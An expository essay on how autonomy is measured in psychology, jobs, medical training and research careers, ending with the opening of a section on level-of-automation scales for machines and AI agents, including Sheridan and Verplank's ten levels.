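Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985, grades people's reasons for what they do. In this theory, a person acts autonomously when she acts willingly, whether or not she acts independently. Howard, Gagné and Bureau point out in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (2017) that a patient who willingly leaves a decision to her doctor is autonomously dependent on him. A woman under a vow of obedience could also score high, because researchers would measure why she obeys rather than how much she decides.

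The theory sorts reasons into types by how far a person has made them her own. The table shows the four main types, with reasons a laboratory technician might have for running her tests carefully.

| Type of motivation | The technician's reason | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | She finds the work interesting | +2 |
| Identified | She thinks reliable tests matter | +1 |
| Introjected | She would feel ashamed of a careless mistake | −1 |
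| External | Her bonus depends on it | −2 |

Some questionnaires add integrated motivation, for activities that express who a person is, and amotivation, for having no reason to act at all. People rate how well each reason applies to them, and researchers average the ratings for each type. They often combine the averages into one number, the Relative Autonomy Index:

RAI = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

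With ratings from 1 to 7, the index runs from −18 to 18. Suppose one employee's averages, in the order of the formula, are 4, 4, 4 and 3. Her index is 8 + 4 − 4 − 6 = 2. A colleague with averages of 2, 2, 2 and 1 has the same index, 4 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 2. The first employee has more of every kind of motivation, including the autonomous kinds, but the index's weights add up to zero, so raising all four averages by the same amount never changes the result.

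The index measures *relative* autonomy, and a manager who wants to know whether her staff feel pushed into their work may need only the balance of their reasons. But that balance predicts some other things poorly. In *A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods*, Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2020) tested how much information the index loses, using six samples totalling 2,665 people, including Belgian employees, Australian volunteers and Canadian school pupils. They predicted outcomes such as burnout, school grades and exercise, first from the separate scores for each type of motivation and then from the index. On average, the index explained only 66 per cent as much of the variation as the separate scores did. Its performance also varied widely by outcome, and among the Canadian pupils it was one of the best predictors of grades and the worst predictor of engagement.

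Howard and colleagues describe an earlier study of competitive swimmers that shows how this can happen. Introjected motivation predicted which swimmers would still be competing after one year, but not after two. External motivation made no clear difference after one year, but swimmers with more of it were less likely to still be competing after two. The index subtracts both types of motivation regardless of the period, so it could not have revealed either pattern.

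### Whether the motives form one line

The index also assumes that the types lie on a single line from external to intrinsic. If they do, neighbouring types should correlate more strongly than distant ones. For example, people who work to avoid shame should be more likely to mention rewards than people who work for enjoyment.

Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence Against the Continuum Structure Underlying Motivation Measures Derived From Self-Determination Theory*, tested this idea with Rasch analysis, a method from educational testing. In a good arithmetic test, pupils who can solve the hard problems can nearly always solve the easy ones. One number for each pupil's ability and one for each problem's difficulty then predict the whole pattern of answers, apart from random noise. Chemolli and Gagné looked for a similar pattern in two questionnaires, one about work and one about studying,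 and found little support for it. On the work questionnaire, about 22 per cent of people answered more erratically than the model predicts, and another 30 per cent answered more regularly. Chemolli and Gagné concluded that researchers should stop using the index and keep the types separate.

These results may be weaker evidence about autonomy than they seem. In both questionnaires, people higher on the fitted line tended to agree more with every item, including those about rewards and punishments, so the line seems to measure how motivated people are in general. If it measured autonomy, external reasons should matter less to people higher up. The test is evidence against summing up a person's whole motivation in one score, but it leaves open whether the types of motivation have an order.

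Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2017) partly defended the continuum in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum*. They condensed existing questionnaires into 24 items covering six types of motivation and gave these to American and Russian samples, asking why they did things such as attend class. They then used multidimensional scaling to plot the types as points on a map, placing two types close together if people's scores on them rose and fell together. Howard, Gagné and Morin (2020), reviewing the dispute in *Putting the Pieces Together*, report that a single line explained between 38 and 71 per cent of the variation across four samples totalling 1,547 participants. A two-dimensional map fitted equally well, and the types formed a semicircle on it. Sheldon and colleagues suggested that the second dimension might be effort, since acting out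 of guilt takes more self-control than doing something for fun or not doing it at all.

The largest test is the 2017 meta-analysis by Howard and colleagues, which pooled 486 samples with more than 205,000 participants. The types of motivation came out in the predicted order, except that integrated motivation was almost impossible to tell apart from its neighbours. A single line accounted for 99.75 per cent of the pattern in the distances between six points. Those distances were calculated from average correlations, so the figure is less impressive than it would be if it described participants' individual answers. The points still fit a line much better than random data would have.

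The types were unevenly spaced. Correlations among the three most autonomous types were between 0.82 and 0.91, while those between neighbouring types at the other end were between 0.51 and 0.60. The distances also varied from one sample to the next, and Howard and colleagues could not explain this by country, age, gender, questionnaire or area of life. Introjected motivation correlated about 0.60 with both external and identified motivation, so it seems to lie halfway between them, but the index puts it one point from external and two points from identified. The meta-analysis therefore supports an order among the types but not the index's weights.

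Other researchers have tried to keep both the line and the separate types by using bifactor modelling, which gives each person a general score for what all the answers have in common and a further score for what is specific to each type. The review by Howard and colleagues describes a study of 1,124 Canadian employees in which the general score looked like a continuum of autonomy. Intrinsic and identified reasons raised it strongly, introjected ones raised it moderately, external ones made almost no difference, and amotivation lowered it. Litalien, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination*, applied the method to 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students and found the same kind of general score. In both studies, the separate types still helped to predict outcomes such as commitment to the employer or intentions to drop out. In an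 earlier study of exercise among 186 students, however, the general score seemed to reflect only how much motivation the students had.

Howard and colleagues conclude that motives differ in both degree and kind, which seems the best reading of the evidence. They contrast motivation with mathematics, where a student must understand multiplication before mastering calculus. Motivation has no such sequence, since a person can simultaneously love her work, need the money and feel guilty about taking a day off. In *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, which covers 344 samples, Howard, Bureau and colleagues likewise attribute the effects of each type of motivation partly to its degree of autonomy and partly to its own character.

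The Canadian result for external motivation can change how people rank. Suppose Ana's averages are 6, 6, 5 and 5, and Ben's are 4, 4, 2 and 2. Ana scores 3 on the index and Ben scores 6, so Ben appears more autonomous. If external motivation is given no weight, as the Canadian study suggests, Ana scores 13 and Ben 10. Sheldon and colleagues found that an index without weights predicted outcomes just as well as the usual one. That is reassuring for research on large groups, but it doesn't show whether Ana or Ben is more autonomous. Ranking motives isn't enough to rank people, because each person has several motives at once.

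The index also measures only how people currently feel about their reasons. The principal investigator whose sponsor deceived him might score near the top because he finds his research question fascinating, even though his interest would probably fail Christman's test.

### Freedom in the job

A person can have autonomous motives in a job that leaves her little to decide, although autonomous motives and job autonomy tend to go together. Osin, Gorbunova and colleagues (2017) found that Russian employees with more autonomous motives also reported more autonomy in their jobs. Most researchers measure the autonomy of the job itself with questionnaires about discretion.

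The best known is the Job Diagnostic Survey, which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published in 1975. It has three questions about autonomy, each with seven possible answers. They concern how much freedom and independence the job gives its holder in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it. Hackman and Oldham used the answers to estimate how motivating a job is:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

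Task identity means doing a whole piece of work from beginning to end, and feedback means finding out from the work how well one is doing. Because the formula multiplies, a very low autonomy score lowers the result however good the rest of the job is. But multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero, which the survey's seven-point scale lacks. Two jobs might both score 5 for the part in brackets, while the first scores 7 for autonomy and 1 for feedback and the second scores 3 and 2. The first job then has the higher result, 35 to 30. If the survey had numbered its answers from 0 to 6, the same replies would have given the first job 4 × 6 × 0 = 0 and the second 4 × 2 × 1 = 8.

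In 1985 James Breaugh, another work psychologist, argued that the usual questions confuse autonomy with working alone. A night watchman sees nobody for hours but may have to follow a fixed route at fixed times, whereas a theatre director works with other people all day and decides a great deal. Breaugh wrote separate questions for three kinds of autonomy: freedom to choose how to do the work (*method* autonomy), to choose when and in what order to do it (*scheduling* autonomy), and to choose or change the standards by which others will judge it (*criteria* autonomy). Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey made a similar division in their 2006 Work Design Questionnaire, but replaced criteria autonomy with freedom to make decisions.

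The division shows differences that a single score hides. A freelance translator might score 7 for scheduling because she works whenever she likes, 4 for methods because her client's style guide settles some of them, and 1 for criteria because the client alone decides whether the result is good. A lecturer with a fixed timetable might score 1 for scheduling, 7 for methods and 4 for criteria, giving the same average of 4. The same division would separate researchers who choose their own experiments from those who also decide what counts as a good result.

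Psychologists usually report the reliability of such questionnaires as Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer the questions on one topic more consistently. For three questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*). Across 48 samples, alpha for the three autonomy questions in the Job Diagnostic Survey ranged from 0.35 to 0.90. These values correspond to average correlations of about 0.15 and 0.75, so in some samples the answers to the three questions were only weakly related. Alpha has been higher for Breaugh's scales, ranging from 0.77 for criteria to 0.97. But a value of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92, which is so high that the three questions are close to being the same question reworded.

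A scale can have high consistency even if people describe their jobs inaccurately. Two clerks with the same duties can give different answers because one of them used to have a much more controlling manager. An employee who has never wanted to change a procedure may not know that her manager would forbid it. For this reason, Paul Spector and Suzy Fox designed the Factual Autonomy Scale (2003) around more concrete questions, such as how often someone tells you what to do and whether you need permission to leave early. They reported that employees and other raters of the same job agreed more on these questions than on those of the Job Diagnostic Survey, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from vague wording. Supervisors' ratings can also be inaccurate, because supervisors may think they leave people alone more than they do.

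### Jaques's time span of discretion

Elliott Jaques proposed to measure a job by its time span of discretion, the longest time its holder works on a task before someone reviews the quality of their judgement. He wanted a measure that did not depend on how employees felt about their jobs, and he developed this one at the Glacier Metal Company in London, where he worked with the managing director, Wilfred Brown. Jaques observed that every job has prescribed parts, which the holder must do in a set way, and discretionary parts, which call for judgement. Poor judgement can take a long time to discover. A typist's mistakes are visible the same day, but a buyer may choose slightly unreliable suppliers for a year before anyone notices.

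To find a job's time span, an interviewer talks to the job holder's manager, because the manager decides what to delegate. The interviewer goes through the tasks the manager assigns, looks for the longest, and asks when it must be finished or when the manager would know whether the work was good enough. Suppose a buyer places dozens of small orders a day but also has to find and test a new steel supplier within nine months. Her time span is nine months, even if she spends most of her week on the small orders.

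As with the minutes that an AI agent works uninterrupted, twice the time need not mean twice the discretion. A gardener who plants a hedge exactly as instructed may wait three years to see whether it grows well. It is also unclear what ends the period. In his later work, Jaques used the target date for the longest task. If a manager sets the buyer a two-year task but reviews her decisions every Friday, her time span is two years by that definition, but perhaps only a week if the review ends the period. Neither figure measures how long she *could* work well without review, so time span is a different kind of quantity from the time horizons that researchers report for AI systems.

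Jaques held that people whose jobs have the same time span will privately name about the same pay as fair, whatever their occupation or actual earnings. He called this amount felt-fair pay. The management consultant Tom Foster, in Science of Business' *Interview Tom Foster Management Skills Blog*, explains how to ask about it. The interviewer first discusses the work, then takes the person away from colleagues and spouse, and then asks what pay would be fair. Foster calls the finding controversial and well documented. However, starting the interview by discussing the length and weight of someone's tasks may influence the figure that person names.

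Roy Richardson carried out the best-known test of the theory at the Honeywell Corporation. The publicity for his book *Fair Pay and Work* describes it as a controlled experiment that established a direct relationship between time span and felt-fair pay, when academics were complaining that the theory had no quantitative support. The GO Society, a group that circulates work on Jaques's ideas, summarises on its website a thesis that found even closer connections at two workplaces. Time span correlated 0.93 with the ranking of jobs and 0.96 with actual pay. These correlations are unusually high for research on work, where half that size is respectable.

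These results are weaker evidence for Jaques than they appear. Senior staff get both the longest assignments and the highest salaries, so time span would follow pay closely in any orderly hierarchy, whether or not anyone thought the pay fair. The thesis did not cover felt-fair pay. It also could not show that time span measures discretion in particular, because skill, experience and responsibility all rose with time span in its data.

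Independent tests have mostly covered parts of the theory. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees and found that the amount of work in a job predicted its actual pay. The employees' ideas of fair pay were stable over three months, which shows that felt-fair pay is more than a passing mood but not that it depends on time span. Carraher and Carraher later surveyed owners of small and medium-sized businesses in Finland and Latvia. They confirmed Jaques's prediction about which owners would be satisfied with their pay, but they asked about fair pay directly instead of measuring time span, which is harder. Jaques, Richardson and a pilot study in school administration all reported measuring time span successfully, but other researchers found it difficult, and this has limited the method's use ever since. On present evidence, time span looks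 like a promising measure of how much a manager delegates, but its connection with fairness needs better tests.

### How closely a supervisor must watch

Hospitals cannot wait years to find out whether a trainee doctor's judgement is sound. They have to decide, often daily, how much she may do and who must be nearby. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005 that training should be organised around such decisions. He divided a doctor's work into units that a supervisor can hand over, such as admitting a patient with chest pain or removing an appendix, and he called them entrustable professional activities. For each one, a trainee moves up a scale:

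1. She may watch, but not do it.
2. She may do it with the supervisor in the room.
3. She may do it with the supervisor elsewhere but able to come quickly.
4. She may do it without supervision.
5. She may supervise others who are learning it.

More autonomy here means needing less supervision for a given activity. The same trainee may be at level 4 for taking a medical history and at level 2 for inserting a line into a large vein, so she has a level for each activity but no overall level. The scale is ordinal because its steps differ in kind. Moving from level 2 to level 3 takes the supervisor out of the room, while moving from level 4 to level 5 adds a new duty.

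The levels are permissions, which supervisors grant based on the ability they observe. They also consider whether a trainee is honest about mistakes and knows when to call for help, so a careful supervisor may have less trust in a trainee who never asks questions.

Many hospitals also use scales that rate a single case after it is over. Surgeons in the United States, for instance, use the Zwisch scale, which runs from "show and tell", where the senior surgeon operates and explains, through active and passive help to supervision only. A low rating can mean that the trainee needed help, that the patient was unusually ill, or that the senior surgeon was in a hurry and took over, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

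Supervisors can also disagree about the same trainee, and the simple percentage of matching ratings exaggerates their agreement. Suppose two supervisors watch the same 100 procedures and give the same level in 80 of them. If each assigns level 3 in 80 per cent of cases and level 4 in the rest, they would agree in 68 per cent of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

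Averaging ratings from many occasions makes the result more reliable. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* ratings a reliability of 0.3*k*/(1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)), or about 0.81 for ten ratings. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If ten supervisors have all heard a rumour that a trainee is careless, the average of their ratings will look more precise but still reflect the rumour.

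Even an accurate rating of a trainee's ability would not determine how much freedom she gets. In American surgical training, supervisors often rate a trainee's performance and her autonomy separately after the same operation, so researchers can compare the autonomy she seems to deserve with the autonomy she receives. In a 2017 study of general surgery programmes, Brian George and colleagues found that supervisors judged trainees near the end of their training competent in most common operations, but let them work almost independently in only a minority. Some of the gap is reasonable, since the senior surgeon remains responsible for the patient, and a trainee may perform well partly because help is at hand. But the gap can leave a surgeon to operate without a senior colleague for the first time after she qualifies, when supervisors no longer rate her work.

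## How the autonomy of research staff varies with role

Researchers can have a say in the problem they work on as well as the method, whereas a trainee surgeon may earn a good deal of freedom over how she operates but doesn't choose the patient's condition. Laboratories often give freedom over the problem and freedom over the method to different people, and the official schemes for grading researchers combine the two in different ways.

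### Choosing the problem and choosing the method

In *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab*, the management scholar Lotte Bailyn (1984) distinguishes between strategic and operational autonomy. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to set one's own research agenda. Operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to attack a problem once someone has set it, within the organisation's resources. A chemist whose manager wants a coating that survives two hundred washes has operational autonomy if she can choose the compounds, the tests and the order of work. She would have much strategic autonomy only if she could also drop coatings and study something else. Breaugh's questions about work methods and schedules concern only operational autonomy.

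Bailyn collected her data over four years in the central research laboratories of a few American and British companies. Managers there tended to think of their staff as academic scientists, who do best when nobody interferes. Some gave recruits no introduction to the laboratory because they thought one would offend professionals. Recruiters competing for graduates of top universities promised more exploratory work than the laboratory usually wanted. Some recruits then received no clear assignment and learned at a merit review that they had picked the wrong project. One researcher told Bailyn that it was possible to do "a perfect job and still be a flop".

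Meanwhile, staff needed signatures for small decisions. They complained that they had no say over the number of people on a project, the choice of technicians or even the light bulbs. Bailyn concluded that the laboratories seemed to grant strategic autonomy while withholding operational autonomy. She explained that managers had to answer for results the company could use, so those who had not given clear assignments at the start tried to control the work later through approvals.

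Most of the staff would have preferred the opposite arrangement. Bailyn judged that only 2 of the 16 people she interviewed in depth at one laboratory, and 3 of 14 at another, wanted the academic kind of freedom. She recognises that scientists who care most about choosing their own problems may avoid industry, and that those who join may come to want what the company rewards. The second possibility resembles the adaptive preferences that worry Mackenzie. We can therefore learn little from these interviews about what scientists in general would want.

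The recruits may also have had less strategic autonomy than they appeared to have. A newcomer could choose almost any project, but her manager could later mark her down for choosing one that the company did not need. If she were asked on a questionnaire whether she was free to choose her own problems, she might truthfully answer yes and get a higher score than her actual autonomy warranted.

Bailyn also met an established scientist with papers and patents, whose managers respected him and left him alone. He said this freedom also meant that his "avenue of movement is closed". When a new supervisor finally told him to develop a particular device, he enjoyed the work. Managers may give a person freedom because they trust him or because they no longer have plans for him, and his discretion would look the same either way.

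### Eighteen researchers on a grid

To test her ideas, Bailyn asked 18 professionals at a consumer products company to rate themselves on both kinds of autonomy. Seven rated their operational autonomy higher, five rated their strategic autonomy higher, and six rated the two equal. The average was 5.9 for operational autonomy and 5.3 for strategic. With so few people and such varied answers, that gap could easily be due to chance.

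The two ratings had a correlation of 0.48, so people with more of one kind of autonomy tended to have more of the other. The square of the correlation is 0.23, so differences in one rating account for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 18 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.77. Some individuals had more of one kind of autonomy than the other, but the sample is too small to establish how common this is across the profession.

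Four people rated themselves high on both strategic and operational autonomy. Three of them had been at the laboratory for more than 15 years, held senior technical posts and ranked in the top quarter of their groups for performance. The fourth, who had been there for five years, said it might be "blasphemous" but the ideal would be less strategic autonomy and a clearer idea of what was relevant. Only three people reported much more strategic than operational autonomy, and two of them were the only newcomers in the sample. This fits Bailyn's account of how laboratories treat recruits, but two people are too few to confirm it, so the account rests mainly on her interviews.

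Bailyn proposed that technical staff generally do best with more operational than strategic autonomy, and research managers with the reverse. In the version of the paper published in 1985, she added how autonomy should change over a career. Operational autonomy should start higher and rise quickly, strategic autonomy should follow, and technical staff should then have several paths to choose from. Anthropic describes its own staff as advancing in much the same order, from specified tasks to assigned goals to choosing problems.

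*Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development* (Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico, 2020) helps explain why this order might make sense. It gives two reasons for letting industrial researchers make decisions: they can make more competent decisions about a specific problem, and autonomy motivates them to put in more effort. A new chemist may already know more than her manager about which compounds to try, so the competence argument supports giving her operational autonomy at once. She is unlikely to know more about what the company can sell. The motivation argument could support either kind of autonomy, depending on which she values.

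### The European profiles

Bailyn's two dimensions also help show what official career schemes reward. The European Commission's *Towards a European Framework for Research Careers* (2011) sets out four profiles, R1 to R4, that employers can use to compare research jobs across countries and sectors. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 18 December 2023 on a European framework* (2023) keeps the profiles and briefly defines them.

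An R1 or "First Stage" researcher works "under supervision", and most people in this profile are working towards a doctorate. To become an R2, or "Recognised Researcher", she needs a doctorate or equivalent experience. The Commission also expects her to have shown that she can "conceive, design, implement and adapt a substantial programme of research". These are mostly operational abilities, although conceiving a programme involves some choice of problem. Under the Council's definition, an R2 researcher has not yet reached "a significant level of independence" in developing her own research, attracting funding or leading a group.

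The step to R3, "Established Researcher", mainly adds strategic autonomy. In the Commission's description, an R3 researcher "identifies research problems and opportunities" in their area and conducts research independently. The Council requires R3 researchers to be able to "independently develop their own research, attract funding, and lead a research group". The deciding criterion for R4, "Leading Researcher", is being "recognised as leading their research field by their peers". This criterion concerns reputation, and R4 researchers may have no more freedom in their own work than they had at R3. The Commission also expects them to develop a vision of the field's future, which could give them influence over what other people study.

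All four profiles depend largely on what a researcher can do or has achieved. An R3 researcher who joins a company and works on problems her manager sets can still develop her own research, so she remains R3 even though she has lost strategic autonomy. The Commission warns that the profiles "do not necessarily relate to seniority" and that someone could stay at R3 for a whole career. The Council likewise advises against always treating the profiles as stages on a path, though it encourages that reading by labelling R1 and R2 "early-career" and R3 and R4 "senior".

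In 2011, the Commission listed the ability to secure research funding as only a desirable competence for R3, whereas the Council made attracting funding part of the definition. This test of independence suits a university, where a scientist without a grant may be unable to run her own group. It is less suitable in a company, where she may get her budget from a manager and never apply for a grant. According to the Council, 56 per cent of researchers in the European Union work in business and 32 per cent in higher education.

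Technicians are outside the four profiles. The Council describes them as highly skilled professionals who work "normally under the supervision of researchers", so they share the condition that defines R1. A technician who has run an electron microscope for twenty years and a student in the first month of a doctorate are both supervised, although the technician probably needs far less help. The Council wants the student's training to develop "intellectual autonomy" through an original project, but it sets no such aim for technicians.

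### Points for independence

The United States government converts similar judgements into numbers. Agencies use the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Research Grade Evaluation Guide* (2006) to place federal researchers who do not manage staff in five pay grades, from GS-11 to GS-15. Evaluators rate each researcher from A to E on four factors: the research assignment; supervisory controls; guidelines and originality; and contributions, impact and stature. The levels are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, doubled for the last factor, and the total determines the grade.

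At level A, the lowest level for supervisory controls, the supervisor "typically assigns specific problems" and makes any decision to stop the work or change the plan. The researcher helps define the problem, develops a plan, and solves ordinary difficulties "with only occasional supervisory input". She therefore has a fair amount of operational autonomy but very little strategic autonomy, which is close to where Bailyn thought a career should start.

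The guide uses levels B and D for work that falls between the levels on either side. At level C, the researcher has "substantial freedom to identify, define, and select specific projects". Strategic autonomy rises most at this level, although the supervisor still approves expensive plans and decides whether to end costly projects. At level E, the supervisor generally only approves staff, money and facilities and gives broad guidance on policy. Technical supervision is "consultative in nature", so little outside control over methods remains. The researcher also looks for the most promising areas of research, but only "in relation to agency program needs", so even the highest level does not give her complete strategic autonomy.

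The factor for guidelines and originality measures how much a researcher has to rely on her own judgement because earlier work offers little help. At level A, existing theories and methods generally apply to the problem. At level C, the literature may be contradictory, or largely absent because the work is new, and at level E guidelines are "almost nonexistent". This is a kind of independence, but it doesn't depend on what anyone allows her to do, since a supervisor could check her work daily even if nothing had been published on the problem.

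The guide also tells evaluators to distinguish supervision from consultation, since researchers may often consult colleagues. A scientist who discusses every result with a statistician can still score E for supervisory controls. An evaluator who measured her exercised independence by counting how often she asked for help would give her a low score. For complex team projects, the guide counts a researcher as independent if she takes a full part in the substance of the work and contributes as much as she would by carrying out a smaller project alone.

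Supervisory controls account for at most 10 of the 50 available points, and contributions, impact and stature account for up to 20, so a researcher can have a higher grade than a colleague who works with much less supervision. The ratings below are invented, but they follow the guide's advice that the levels for different factors should rarely differ by more than two.

| Factor | Researcher X | Researcher Y |
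|---|---|---|
| Research assignment | C: 6 | D: 8 |
| Supervisory controls | E: 10 | B: 4 |
| Guidelines and originality | C: 6 | D: 8 |
| Contributions, impact and stature | C: 12 | D: 16 |
| Total | 34 | 36 |
| Grade | GS-13 | GS-14 |

Y has the higher grade because of harder work and a stronger reputation, although a supervisor controls more of what Y does. Researchers can also have the same grade despite very different supervision. A researcher at level C on the other three factors gets 24 points from them. Level A for supervisory controls, where a supervisor assigns her problems, would bring her total to 26, and level E, where the supervisor only offers advice, would bring it to 34. Both totals fall within GS-13, so her autonomy can't be inferred from her pay grade.

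The guide may still be a sound pay scale, since an agency can reasonably pay more for important discoveries than for working alone. Under what the guide calls the "person-in-job" concept, a creative scientist can turn a modest assignment into a larger one, and her grade may rise with it. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management therefore allows her to have the same grade as her supervisor and, in rare cases, a higher one. Even if her grade is higher, her supervisor may still evaluate her results and set priorities that limit her choice of problems.

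Some federal scientists rank above level E, the top of the original five-level scale. The US Geological Survey's *Research Grade Evaluation (RGE) Degree Level G Criteria* give its review panels a way to score these researchers. An evaluator restricted to the original five levels would give all of them the same score, which statisticians call a ceiling effect.

### Averages for whole occupations

Another way to compare roles is to ask the people who do them. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes a question on how much freedom workers have to make decisions without supervision, with answers from 1 (no freedom) to 5 (a lot of freedom). Another question is about how far workers can determine their own tasks, priorities and goals. This second question covers both of Bailyn's dimensions, because choosing daily tasks requires operational autonomy and choosing goals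 requires some strategic autonomy.

O*NET averages the answers within an occupation and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (average − 1) / 4

If half the people in an occupation report some freedom (4) and half report a lot (5), the average is 4.5 and the score is about 88. An occupation gets the same score if seven people in eight report a lot of freedom and the eighth reports none (1). In research, one occupational title can cover very different ranks. A biologist in her first industrial job and a colleague who directs a programme may belong to the same occupation, but their average would describe neither of them. Comparing scientists with technicians or research managers would hide these differences within each group.

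Averaging also assumes that the steps between ordinal answers are equal, so O*NET's scores are much more useful for broad comparisons between occupations than for deciding whether one researcher is more autonomous than another.

### Freedom and good research

Laboratories grant autonomy partly because they expect better research from it. The classic study of that expectation is *Scientists in organizations* (Pelz and Andrews, 1976), first published in 1966. Pelz and Andrews surveyed scientists and engineers in university, government and industrial laboratories, and asked how much influence they had over their own technical goals. They then compared the answers with the respondents' output and with colleagues' judgements of their work. Their measure of autonomy is close to strategic autonomy, because it concerns goals.

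Autonomy was most useful to scientists in moderately coordinated departments. In the most loosely coordinated departments, the most autonomous scientists had no such advantage. Pelz and Andrews thought that people there could become isolated from colleagues who would otherwise question their ideas or bring them new problems. On this account, scientists need some contact with other people's needs to make good use of their freedom. Bailyn's recruits seem to have lacked that contact, since they had nobody to tell them what the company needed.

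A survey taken at one time can't show whether autonomy improved people's work or whether managers gave autonomy to people who already did good work. Isolation in a loose department could likewise be either a cause or a result of poor performance. According to Heinze et al. (2009), sociologists often studied how organisations affect scientific productivity until the mid-1970s, but knowledge of how they affect *creative* research remains fragmented.

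A small field study suggests that the type of work matters too. *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* compared 32 scientists who worked alone on their projects, some with high autonomy and some with low. Among those doing development, the ones with high autonomy found their work more gratifying and got on better with others, but there were no such differences among those doing research.

This result is surprising if one expects research scientists to care most about freedom. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management distinguishes development, where the problem has usually been defined in advance, from research, which allows relative freedom to explore. Research scientists in the low-autonomy group may therefore have had enough freedom already, so more of it made little difference to them. But if the 32 scientists were spread evenly over the four combinations of work and autonomy, each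 group had only eight people, and a real difference among the research scientists could easily have gone undetected.

### Who sets a university scientist's agenda

Bailyn contrasts industrial laboratories with universities, where the academic ideal includes choosing one's own problems and publishing the results freely. Tenure, which protects professors from dismissal, developed to defend that freedom against outside pressure. She adds that even academic science falls short of this ideal. *Professional Autonomy in English and Dutch universities* (Leisyte, 2008) describes the management models of the 1980s and 1990s as a more direct political attack on the autonomy of universities and their staff.

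*Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?* (Schimank, 2025) lists others who may want a say in what a scientist studies: ministries, university managers, funding organisations, companies, churches, political parties and patient groups. These groups have different powers, so a scientist's strategic autonomy depends on who is trying to influence her and what they can withhold. A patient group can try to persuade an epidemiologist to study a neglected disease, but her university can change her teaching load and a funder can refuse to pay for the study.

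Other limits come from the scientist's own career and discipline. *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?* explains that past choices shape a researcher's later skills and preferences, and that each field has a collective agenda of important next steps. A particle physicist may be allowed to take up medieval history, but she lacks the training, and her colleagues' questions will probably interest her more. Schimank considers such a change compatible with freedom of research if it comes from her own desire and insight, but not if someone imposes it on her.

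That condition makes personal autonomy relevant again. A physicist may have full permission to leave the field a dean pressed him into twenty years ago, but his interest in it might fail Christman's test, like that of the investigator whose sponsor deceived him.

A shared agenda limits a researcher's autonomy, but it also helps her work. A field's open questions give her problems to work on and colleagues who can tell her whether she has solved them. If Pelz and Andrews are right about coordination, a scientist who ignored that agenda entirely might have more strategic autonomy but do worse research.

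### Three people whose ranks mislead

A senior engineer, a doctoral student and a principal investigator may each be free to decide different things. The engineer runs a team at a company that makes medical sensors. Her director sets the goal, a sensor that works for ten days without recalibration, and she decides almost everything about how to reach it. The student has a personal scholarship and a supervisor who told him to find a topic that interests him. He has chosen one, but he needs a signature to order reagents and must wait for a technician to run his samples. The principal investigator leads a university group and won a four-year grant by promising three specific studies. She chooses the staff and methods but can't drop a study without asking the funder.

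The student has the most strategic autonomy of the three and the engineer has the least, even though the student is lowest in conventional rank. The table gives each of them invented scores out of ten on Bailyn's dimensions.

| | Strategic autonomy | Operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 2 | 9 |
| Doctoral student | 8 | 3 |
| Principal investigator | 5 | 7 |

In each pair, one person scores higher on strategic autonomy and the other on operational autonomy, so an overall ranking needs a weight for each dimension. Let *w* be the weight on strategic autonomy and 1 − *w* the weight on operational autonomy. The engineer's total is then 9 − 7*w*, the student's is 3 + 5*w*, and the principal investigator's is 7 − 2*w*. The engineer comes first if *w* is below 0.4, the principal investigator if *w* is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and the student if *w* is higher. A university that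 valued the choice of problems and a company that valued the freedom to solve them could therefore accept the same scores and still disagree about who was most autonomous.

The principal investigator's position also shows a difficulty with defining independence by success in attracting funds. Winning the grant helps to qualify her as an R3 researcher and pays for staff and equipment she would otherwise lack, but it also commits her to particular questions. A colleague with no grant might be free to change his topic but have no money to study the new one. Under the European definition, she would count as the more independent of the two, though he might score higher on strategic autonomy alone.

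Her freedom also changes over time. While she was writing the proposal, she could choose among many research questions, within the limits of what the funder was likely to support. Two years into the grant, she has little choice over them until the next application, although she may make operational decisions every day. If a survey asked whether she chooses her own goals, her answer would depend on when she was asked, even if her job and abilities had stayed the same.

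## Level scales for machines and AI agents

Engineers who automate part of a job also have to decide what the person in charge will still do. The first level scales for machines listed the options, much like the levels of supervision hospitals use for trainees. Most scales for AI agents descend from those lists, but they now grade different things. Some grade what an agent can do, and others grade what it is allowed to do, how much it involves its user or whether it recognises its own limits.

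### Ten levels for an undersea robot

In the 1970s, the operator of an undersea vehicle worked from a distance, guiding a mechanical arm through delayed signals and poor pictures. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how much of this work a computer could take over. They described ten ways to divide a decision, which in shortened form are:

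1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. It selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. It selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always reports what it did.
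8. It does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. It does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the human should know.
10. It also decides whether to do the job at all.

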